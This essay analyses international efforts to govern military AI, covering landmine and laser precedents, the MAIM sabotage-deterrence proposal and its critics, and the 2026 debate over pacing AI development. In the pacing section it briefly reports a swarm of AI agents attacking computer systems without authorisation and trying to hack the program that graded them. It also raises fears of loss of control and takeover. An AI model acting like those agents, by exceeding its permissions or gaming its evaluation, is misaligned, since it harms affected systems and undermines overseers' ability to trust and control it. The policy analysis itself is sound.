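The laser ban passed under the same consensus rule, so the rule alone cannot explain the delay over autonomous weapons. Armies gave up very little in 1995, because the protocol banned only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. They kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful in almost every kind of weapon, and Russia, the United States and China all expect to need it against each other.

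The landmine treaty is the model for getting around a veto. In May 1996 a CCW conference agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines. That October Canada invited willing governments to come back and sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated outside the CCW, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and refused an American request for an exception for Korea. By December 1997, 122 governments had signed.

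The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join the treaty, but it still seems to have helped. Recorded casualties from mines and similar explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, and even the United States almost stopped using the mines. But restraint weakened when governments felt threatened. The United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Burkhalter (2026) notes that several countries have recently left the treaty. They include Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which all border Russia.

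A treaty on autonomous weapons modelled on the landmine ban would be harder to verify. A mine is a recognisable object, but a software update could let a piloted drone choose its own targets, and an inspector might see no difference from the outside. Visitors to Soviet biological laboratories had a similar difficulty. Campaigners are considering the landmine route anyway. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

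### Was it sensible to wait?

The best argument for delay is that for years nobody could say exactly what a treaty should ban. The experts did not agree on a definition, even provisionally, until the end of 2025. A broad definition might have outlawed the guns that have automatically defended warships against incoming missiles since the 1980s, while China's definition would have banned almost nothing. The United States has also argued that autonomous weapons could aim more accurately and so kill fewer civilians. If so, an early ban would have led to more civilian deaths. The figures from Ukraine partly support this argument, but they measure how often drones hit their targets, not whether the targets were the right ones.

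Members could have restricted part of the technology without first defining all of it. They could have begun with weapons that select people as targets without human approval and left missile defences unrestricted, much as the laser protocol did with rangefinders. States still disagreed about definitions in 2025, when they argued over whether the rules should cover only "lethal" systems. Reaching Critical Will warned that this limit would leave other autonomous weapons completely unregulated.

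Uncertainty explains the delay in the first few years of talks much better than the delay in the last few. If it had been the main cause throughout, resistance should have faded as the definition became clearer, but American opposition hardened between 2023 and 2026. Russia's last objections in Geneva were to negotiating and to prohibitions, neither of which depends on the definition.

The effects of the delay are harder to judge. A treaty in 2021 would probably not have included Russia or the United States, and Ukraine might well have left it after the invasion, so the war might have been much the same. The delay has more clearly reduced the chances of an agreement. In 2014 governments were mostly being asked to give up weapons they did not have. By 2028 more of them will have companies that make autonomous weapons and units trained to use them, and some will be relying on these weapons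 in a war.

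## The proposal to deter a race to superintelligence by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to deter states from trying to dominate others by building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that tried this would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The proposal does not depend on every government's agreement, whereas at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, one government could hold up rules by refusing to agree.

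*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, put forward the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They presented MAIM partly as a forecast of what frightened governments would do anyway, and partly as advice on how to make this less dangerous. The forecast and the advice need separate arguments. If sabotage would probably start a war, that is a good reason to reject the advice, but governments might still resort to it.

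### How the threat is supposed to work

The argument starts from a commitment problem. A state with sole control of superintelligence might invent new weapons quickly enough to overwhelm its rivals and even disarm their nuclear forces, and it could not be held to any earlier promise. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published that September, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by American promises. The leading state might also lose control of its system, so even its allies would have a reason to stop it.

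The second part of the argument is that rivals could stop an attempt to build superintelligence. The data centres needed for the most advanced AI are hard to bury because they are so large and give off so much heat. Their chips come from a fragile supply chain, and security at most AI companies is lax.

Hendrycks and his colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Companies already use AI to help their researchers, but a recursion would run at machine speed without human researchers. A lead of a few months over a rival might then grow into an overwhelming one.

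The threatened responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. By starting with the mildest responses, a government would show that it was serious while giving the other side time to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to keep these threats under control. Rivals should explain the escalation ladder to each other and discuss which projects they find intolerable, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. They should build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals lose hope of disrupting them. In time, inspections and technical checks on where chips are could supplement spying. The threat of sabotage is also supposed to give states a reason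 to let inspectors in.

### What comes from the Cold War

MAIM's name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither gains by striking first. MAIM borrows the idea that both sides are safer when both are vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that each could still retaliate against the other. Under MAIM, lightly protected data centres would serve much the same purpose as undefended cities.

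The precedents for the threatened sabotage, however, come from the history of preventive action. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes among them Russell's demand for an ultimatum to the Soviet Union and the American plans to attack China's nuclear plants. The original paper used the phrase "preventive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja prefer "preemption" and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They can call it preemption because they regard a rival's sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to a state's survival. But the saboteur would have to act while the rival's AI system was still only partly trained, before any attack was under way.

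| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A project that might lead to dominance |
| Main kind of deterrence | Punishment | Denial, with punishment higher up the ladder |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its project, at first |
| What happens if the deterrer waits for proof | It can still retaliate | It may be too late to act |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, shows why the difference matters. In its nuclear case, a state gains by striking first only if the prize is worth more than

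V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

where π is the chance of destroying all the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the strike. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, a prize of 122 is enough to justify it, but if the chance is 10% the prize has to exceed 9,100. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make it safe for both sides to wait.

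The model's AI race has no equivalent of those weapons. Whoever comes second is left with almost nothing, and if the winner loses control of its system, the loser shares the disaster. Unlike in a nuclear standoff, a state cannot escape the damage by holding back, so even a terrible risk may not persuade it to wait. MAIM is in effect an attempt to add the missing penalty for going ahead.

Critics often point out that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven, including an unmistakable trigger, clear attribution and near-certain retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard. They say they use the nuclear parallel to explain MAIM, not to prove that it would work, and that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something more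 stable. They add that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage may deter a state even if it could never prove who was responsible.

This answer is fair, but it weakens the case for MAIM. If MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, the long absence of nuclear war is little evidence that MAIM would keep the peace. The record of strikes on nuclear programmes is better evidence, and it is mixed: strikes sometimes delayed a programme and sometimes made the target more determined.

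Hendrycks and Khoja want early acts of sabotage on the ladder to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, but the rival may learn nothing from sabotage that nobody can trace. In a race between two countries, the victim could probably guess who was responsible, but it could also wrongly blame the other country for an ordinary fire or software fault.

### Can rivals see each other's projects?

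A state has to find a dangerous project before sabotaging it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could reliably find such projects. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to notice. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model developed for far less money than leading American ones, and senior American officials said the model had surprised them.

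Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and that the work is spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying could also make matters worse, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to reach it first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be just as dangerous without MAIM. They argue that two governments racing in secret would still fear each other's breakthroughs and might still attack too early, and that MAIM at least includes proposals for inspection. This is a good defence of the inspections but a less convincing one of the threats, because a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has made no such promise.

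Such a report could be wrong more often than right, even if intelligence agencies recognised most real bids for dominance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agencies are watching 1,000 suspected projects, of which 50 are real bids. If they recognise 80% of the real bids and raise the alarm over 10% of the other 950 projects, they will produce 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Only about 30% of the alarms would be correct. A government that attacked at every alarm would hit more than two harmless projects for each real bid, and would still miss 10 real bids.

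The agencies could check again before anyone acts. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, the results are much better.

| Suspected projects that are real bids | Alarms that are real after one check | Alarms that are real after two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |

But a rule that requires both checks to agree would miss 18 of the 50 real bids instead of 10, and there might not be time for the second check if a project moves fast. The checks may not be independent either. Two agencies that see the same large shipment of chips may both mistake a new cloud-computing service for a secret weapons project, as most American agencies misread the same aluminium tubes in Iraq.

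Whether to act on an alarm that is 30% likely to be real depends on the stakes. Suppose a rival's success would be a loss of 100, an attack would prevent it half the time, and retaliation and the risk of a wider war count as a loss of 10. Attacking then avoids an expected loss of 15, so it is worthwhile. If an attack would work only a quarter of the time, it avoids 7.5 and is not worthwhile. But if a government puts the loss at 1,000, because it expects to lose its independence for good, attacking is worthwhile even with a one-in-four chance of success and a 5% chance that the alarm is real. The more a government believes in the premises of MAIM, the weaker the evidence it needs to attack, unless it thinks the attack could lead to an equally great disaster.

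Each additional state makes false alarms more common. The danger with sabotage may therefore be that some state acts, rather than that nobody does, as with Diekmann's volunteers. Suppose three governments watch the same projects independently, with the accuracy given above, and each acts on its own alarm. They will catch nearly every real bid, but 27% of the harmless projects will also set off at least one alarm. Only about 16% of the projects they attack will then be real bids.

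False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a threat works only if a state can avoid the penalty by behaving well. If governments attack 80% of real bids for superintelligence and 10% of harmless projects, a state that gives up its bid reduces its risk of attack by 70 percentage points. If nervous governments attack half of the harmless projects too, giving up the bid reduces the risk by only 30 points, and the state may decide to go ahead.

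### Where to draw the line

Nuclear powers know that a nuclear attack is intolerable, but it is much harder to say when an AI project becomes intolerable. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which a country advances its AI project in steps so small that no single step seems to justify an attack.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the line that a rival must not cross. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor the line, and both must understand where it is.

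Abecassis thinks a ban on fully automated research fails these tests. It comes so late that rivals might have only days or weeks to respond. Companies also make general improvements to their models, so a system meant to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, and even its makers cannot predict by how much. Finally, states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but they may need the inspections to know when to threaten it.

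Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "sufficiently", and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Governments could start with a vague warning and make it clearer through regular talks.

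A vague line works better when the worst violations are obvious, as in the power grid example, where everyone would notice a failure. With AI research, governments may disagree about whether anything has happened at all. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle were arguably already visible, because AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering. It is hard to see how a government could decide to attack over a development that careful observers describe as "arguably" visible.

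Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that deterring particular uses of military AI is probably easier than deterring its development. A government cannot easily explain what it forbids if it cannot describe the future system or the signs that one is near. Cyber weapons suggest the same conclusion, since great powers have failed to stop each other from developing and using them in general but have had more success in deterring specific attacks.

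The difficulty for MAIM is that deterring the use of superintelligence may come too late. If superintelligence gave its owner complete dominance, nobody could punish the owner for using it. Lonergan doubts that developing superintelligence would lead so directly to military power, because armed forces would still have to adopt it and learn to use it. If that took years, rivals could watch for specific weapons, which are easier to identify than a research method.

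Abecassis would instead move the line to a much earlier stage. He suggests restricting the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors could check compliance with either limit more easily, but states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say their proposed inspections could also support earlier lines. That would make the scheme more workable, but also closer to an arms-control treaty.

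### How much sabotage would achieve

Sabotage might not achieve much. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild data centres, move its work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. MIRI's essay estimates that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

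A delay could still matter if the race is close. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. If sabotage delayed the American project by six months but not the Chinese one, it would erase that lead. If the United States then sabotaged the Chinese project and delayed it by as much, the gap would return to what it was before. Both countries would have a little more time to make their systems safe, but they would also have a new reason to distrust each other.

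Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. A state threatened with sabotage may have little reason to stop its project voluntarily, because it would lose much the same thing by stopping as by carrying on until its rivals sabotaged it.

Suppose a state values success at 100 and loses 5 by making an attempt. If failure brings no other penalty, the state gains by trying unless sabotage works more than 95% of the time. If a failed attempt also brings a punishment that the state values at a loss of 50, sabotage only has to work a little over 63% of the time to deter it. Abecassis similarly argues that sabotage alone probably cannot deny a state superintelligence, so MAIM would have to rely on threats against other targets, which are more likely to lead to war.

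Hendrycks and Khoja have two replies. First, defending data centres, companies and supply chains against sabotage would take so much time and money that it would slow the project even if nobody attacked. Second, MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that faces growing pressure over its riskiest methods may choose safer ones, and a state that ignores every warning reveals its intentions, which makes a stronger response easier to justify.

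The practical reply seems right as long as AI needs enormous data centres. It would weaken if AI also made data centres easier to defend. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a future in which AI projects resist both cyberattacks and covert sabotage, leaving only the threat of missiles, and calls that situation dangerously unstable. States could no longer use milder attacks to give a warning without starting a war.

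### The risk of war

The state whose project is threatened can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who considered attacking American data centres would have to take that seriously, and might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected them to back down, they would not believe the Chinese threat.

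Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence. Without any shared understanding, they argue, a country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry and no hope of catching up, might choose outright preventive war. They regard a state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor and sabotage as a form of self-defence. They expect other governments to agree as the stakes become clearer, and point out that nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

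MAIM's proponents are right that a race would be dangerous with or without it, and the choice is between ways of managing the danger. But the other side need not accept that sabotage is self-defence. An AI data centre also serves hospitals, banks and ordinary companies, and its owners would insist, perhaps truthfully, that they had no plan to dominate anyone.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI was plainly improving itself rapidly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

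Oscar Delaney later tried to estimate how likely the whole sequence was. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the forecast into three steps, each depending on the one before, and assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead:

| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
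| China's sabotage then delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance of the peaceful outcome. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China's sabotage succeeds and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which is the path most likely to lead to a major war. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and small changes to them affect the results a good deal. Raising the probability of each step to 80% would double the chance of the peaceful outcome to 51%.

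Delaney allows that MAIM, though a dangerous way to force a long pause, might be worthwhile if humanity is very unlikely to control superintelligence without one. It would not be worthwhile if nuclear war is the greater danger.

### Would superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

The proposal assumes that superintelligence would let its owner dominate even a nuclear power. James Fearon, whose bargaining model of war was discussed at the start, thinks it probably would not. He says so in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a September 2025 RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

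Fearon argues that an AI would need to help its owner either destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop all of them from arriving. Destroying them all requires finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft at the same time, in an operation nobody can rehearse. If a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys all of them only 37% of the time. Even at 99.9% each, the attacker fails about one time in ten, and a single surviving launcher may be enough to destroy a city.

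The defender could make the attacker's task harder by using decoys, keeping its command systems off computer networks and choosing routes at random, which even a highly intelligent AI could not predict. If the attacker had a near-perfect missile defence, the defender would have more reason to find other ways to deliver its bombs. Fearon points to North Korea, which the United States cannot safely invade even though its economy is tiny compared with America's. He concludes that a rival's lead in AI does not justify panic or costly and dangerous policies, and he worries more that AI will help small groups make biological weapons.

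If Fearon is right, the case for MAIM is weaker. A nuclear state has less to fear from a rival's superintelligence, so it has less reason to attack, and an attack remains extremely dangerous because the rival's nuclear weapons still work. But Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own, so his argument does not address the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI.

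Rendall and colleagues also object to how Fearon treats superintelligence. He doubts the value of trying to define something we cannot yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. That is true, but it shows only that nobody should be certain superintelligence could not defeat nuclear weapons. The engineering obstacles Fearon describes are a good reason to think it probably could not.

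Governments might attack even if Fearon is right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. A Chinese government that wrongly expected America to disarm it could have the same motive for a preventive attack as one that expected it correctly. Mueller therefore advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate the military value of AI, though companies looking for investors have an incentive to do so. MAIM's supporters can make the threat of sabotage credible only by persuading governments that a rival's superintelligence would be catastrophic for them, but this may also persuade those governments to race or to attack early.

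*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) presents a game-theory model with four possible worlds. In one of them, two states race even though both think the race will probably end in ruin, because each is even more afraid of the advantage the other would gain by finishing first. A believable threat of sabotage might help them stop racing by making it less likely that either could finish first. An unreliable threat could leave them still racing and also attacking each other's data centres.

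### Resilience instead of vulnerability

Mueller also questions whether China would want to attack. Its leaders might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, then copy the results and put them to better use, in which case spying would be more valuable to them than sabotage. He describes three ways a government could try to prevent an attack: protect its AI projects so that attacks look unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make the peaceful alternative more attractive. A state can combine these up to a point, but the better it protects its data centres, the less it can reassure rivals by leaving them vulnerable.

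MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage, while most later proposals from RAND favor protecting them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

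In one respect, resilience resembles the nuclear balance more closely than MAIM does. The superpowers could wait during a crisis because their weapons would survive an attack, and a country whose AI industry could survive sabotage would likewise have less reason to panic about it. But resilient data centres would preserve the leader's ability to pull ahead, which is what its rivals fear, whereas submarines preserved each side's ability to punish the other. Resilience is therefore likely to reassure rivals only if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, or if they receive some other guarantee.

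American policy advice has also been moving away from MAIM. *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda published in July 2026, ranks a national AI deterrence strategy tenth in importance and says it would fill a significant gap. The strategy would threaten sanctions and other specified responses to deter foreign governments from stealing American AI models or sabotaging American AI infrastructure. If those threats worked, China would lose much of its ability to stop an American bid for dominance, and the deterrence would no longer be mutual.

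## Historical arguments for slowing or controlling AI

In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies began asking for limits on how fast their own industry may advance. People on every side of the resulting dispute appeal to history, comparing AI research with the Manhattan Project, an AI treaty with the 1946 plans for controlling atomic energy, and cooperation between the United States and China with the alliance against Hitler. Most of these proposals rely on laws and agreements, whereas MAIM relies on threats of sabotage. The history is therefore useful mainly as evidence of whether rivals reach agreements in time and keep them.

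### The dispute over pacing

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The blogger thezvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown rather than begin one.

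The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. This is harder to escape than the volunteer's dilemma, in which one willing player is enough, because nearly every leading developer has to take part.

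The US government had already intervened over particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. But a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so controls on release may not slow development much.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire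 internet.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dared the companies to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to get rules that would keep out competitors.

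At the White House on 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets the accord as a decision to let the industry regulate itself.

On 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His outline includes risk assessments, audits and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact. Sacks replied that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules, but firms making small, specialised models could not. VandeHei and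 Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay.

Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large firms, but a law could exempt small developers, and Amodei's outline is for the most advanced models. The companies' motives are harder to judge. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators and delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, which a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have avoided. But six weeks is a short delay, and a company can sincerely fear a technology and still benefit from its regulation. Sacks's dare also does not address the employees' stated reason for wanting government help, which was that a company slowing down alone would lose ground without slowing its rivals.

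### How much time a lead over China provides

Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

This limit is quite strict. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that the United States was six months ahead. With that lead, if Chinese companies did not slow down, American companies would lose their lead after a year at half speed, or after two years at three-quarters speed. Either way, they would gain six months to make their systems safe. Two waits of 90 days, or three of 60, would use up the same lead.

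Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities. On these figures, American companies could not gain that much time by slowing down unless China also slowed down or the American lead grew. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued for increasing the lead. It urged the US government to tighten controls on advanced chips and stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and warned that the opportunity to "lock in that lead" might not last.

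The two proposals are consistent, since a larger lead allows a longer slowdown. But the Chinese government would see a rival trying to get further ahead while promising to use its lead responsibly. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and China has no more reason to trust the promise than Stalin had in 1946.

The calculation may underestimate how long the American lead would last. If Chinese companies progress partly by copying American models, they would also slow down when American companies did. The calculation may also exaggerate what a lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginally better model would produce military domination. Manufacturing, energy, engineers, allies and logistics matter too, and China is strong in several of these.

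Opponents of AI arms control also cite history. In an essay for NIPP, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down. They compare the likely result of an agreement with Germany's record under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control.

Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles, and France and Britain knew about the main violations but had no response that both were willing to carry out. That is a reason to agree on penalties as well as a reason to distrust treaties. The Soviet Union built a large radar that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade, but it also destroyed more than 1,800 missiles in front of American inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Its secret biological weapons program is a better example for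 Dodge and Hochberg, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors.

Supporters of a pause usually respond to the charge that it would hand China the lead by saying that they want China to stop too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes Pause AI, a campaign group at the extreme end of the AI safety movement, which asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that includes China. This answers the charge, provided that China signs the treaty and other governments can check that it is complying.

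### Wartime coalitions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to work towards superintelligence, thinks military history shows that rivals who distrust each other can work together against a common danger. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) lists seven alliances between former or current rivals. It compares superintelligence to an enemy so dangerous that the United States and China should put aside their quarrel, as Churchill put aside his with the Soviet Union when Germany invaded it.

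The dates of the alliances matter as much as the fact that rivals joined them.

| Coalition, with MIRI's dates | Enemy's first attack or seizure | When the members combined |
|---|---|---|
| Greek cities against Persia, 481–479 BC | Invasion of Greece, 480 BC | The year before |
| Holy League against the Ottomans, 1571–73 | Landing on Cyprus, July 1570 | Ten months after |
| Crimean War alliance against Russia, 1854–56 | Occupation of the Danubian principalities, July 1853 | Eight months after |
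| Allies in the First World War, 1914–18 | Attacks on Serbia, Belgium and France, summer 1914 | France and Russia twenty years before, most others after |
| Allies in the Second World War, 1939–45 | Invasion of Poland, September 1939 | Britain and France before, the Soviet Union and United States in 1941 |
| Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan, 1936–46 | Seizure of Manchuria, September 1931 | Five years after |
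| Coalition against the Islamic State, 2014–19 | Capture of Mosul, June 2014 | Three months after |

Only the Greeks formed their coalition before the attack, and Persia had already invaded ten years earlier and lost at Marathon. In both world wars, some members were already allies, but the rest joined after the fighting began. The other four coalitions formed late. The Holy League won the naval battle of Lepanto in October 1571, but by then the Ottomans had taken the last fortress on Cyprus, and they kept the island.

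Churchill's partnership with Stalin is itself a case of delay. Britain and France tried and failed to form an alliance with the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939, when one might have deterred Germany. Stalin made a pact with Hitler instead and fought Germany only after it invaded the Soviet Union two years later.

MIRI also chose coalitions that formed, so its list leaves out the many that never did, such as one to save Ethiopia or Czechoslovakia. The seven cases show that fear can lead states that hate each other to ally, but they give little reason to expect this to happen early. Most of the coalitions could recover from a late start because the enemy's first attack did not destroy them. MIRI believes that a superintelligence nobody could control might end human civilisation, in which case it would be too late to form a coalition.

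A smaller disaster might come first and serve as a warning, as Marathon did for the Greeks. The OpenAI incident had some of this effect, since it helped to convince Amodei. By his account, the White House has also taken steps towards a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other, which is still far from a joint halt.

Another difficulty is that MIRI thinks its agreement might have to last for decades, while the longest-lived coalition on its list lasted ten years. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists were fighting each other again well before ten years had passed. Venice left the Holy League after two years and made a separate peace. MIRI acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat, and wants governments to use a halt to solve the problems that made it necessary.

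MIRI acknowledges possible objections that the threat from AI is not clear, not external or not possible to defeat. For a coalition, the lack of clarity seems the most serious. Greek cities could argue about Persia's terms, but they knew its army existed. In the future MIRI describes as plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other only has doubts. Kissinger's warning about collective security applies here because governments that see a threat differently will accept very different sacrifices to stop it.

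### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the standard example for people who want the United States to race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Supporters of a national project argue that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage, that a race for it is unavoidable, and that democracies should therefore win it and use their lead to protect themselves. They think it is naive to hope for cooperation with China.

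The original Manhattan Project shows that a government can turn a scientific discovery into a weapon within a few years if it spends enough. It is a less encouraging precedent for racing a rival. American and British scientists feared a German bomb, but by 1942 Germany had given up any serious attempt to build one during the war. Allied investigators found this out in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project as a result, but nearly everyone else carried on.

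Winning also did not give the United States a lasting lead. Soviet spies infiltrated the project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. The philosopher Toby Ord has used this history to argue that researchers should not leave AI safety work until just before they build a powerful system. He reasons that even with security like that at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak, rivals would stay close behind, and the leader would have very little time for safety.

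Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She believes analysts have paid too little attention to three of them: the Manhattan Project framing, safety, and command and control. On command and control, she notes that an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and that the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that may later harm millions of people. The harm would come more slowly, as other people used the model for attacks. She thinks the government needs time to deal with such dangers.

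A national project would not necessarily help. It would move the decision from company heads to the government, and perhaps to a single president. It would also make slowing down harder, since a government that had justified the spending by the need to beat China would find it awkward to stop while China continued.

### What AI treaties take from 1946

Several proposals for an AI treaty resemble the Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan, the American schemes to put atomic energy under international control. The AI proposals would control advanced chips instead of uranium. Like uranium, these chips are scarce, physical and necessary for the dangerous activity. A few companies make nearly all of them, so governments could in principle track them.

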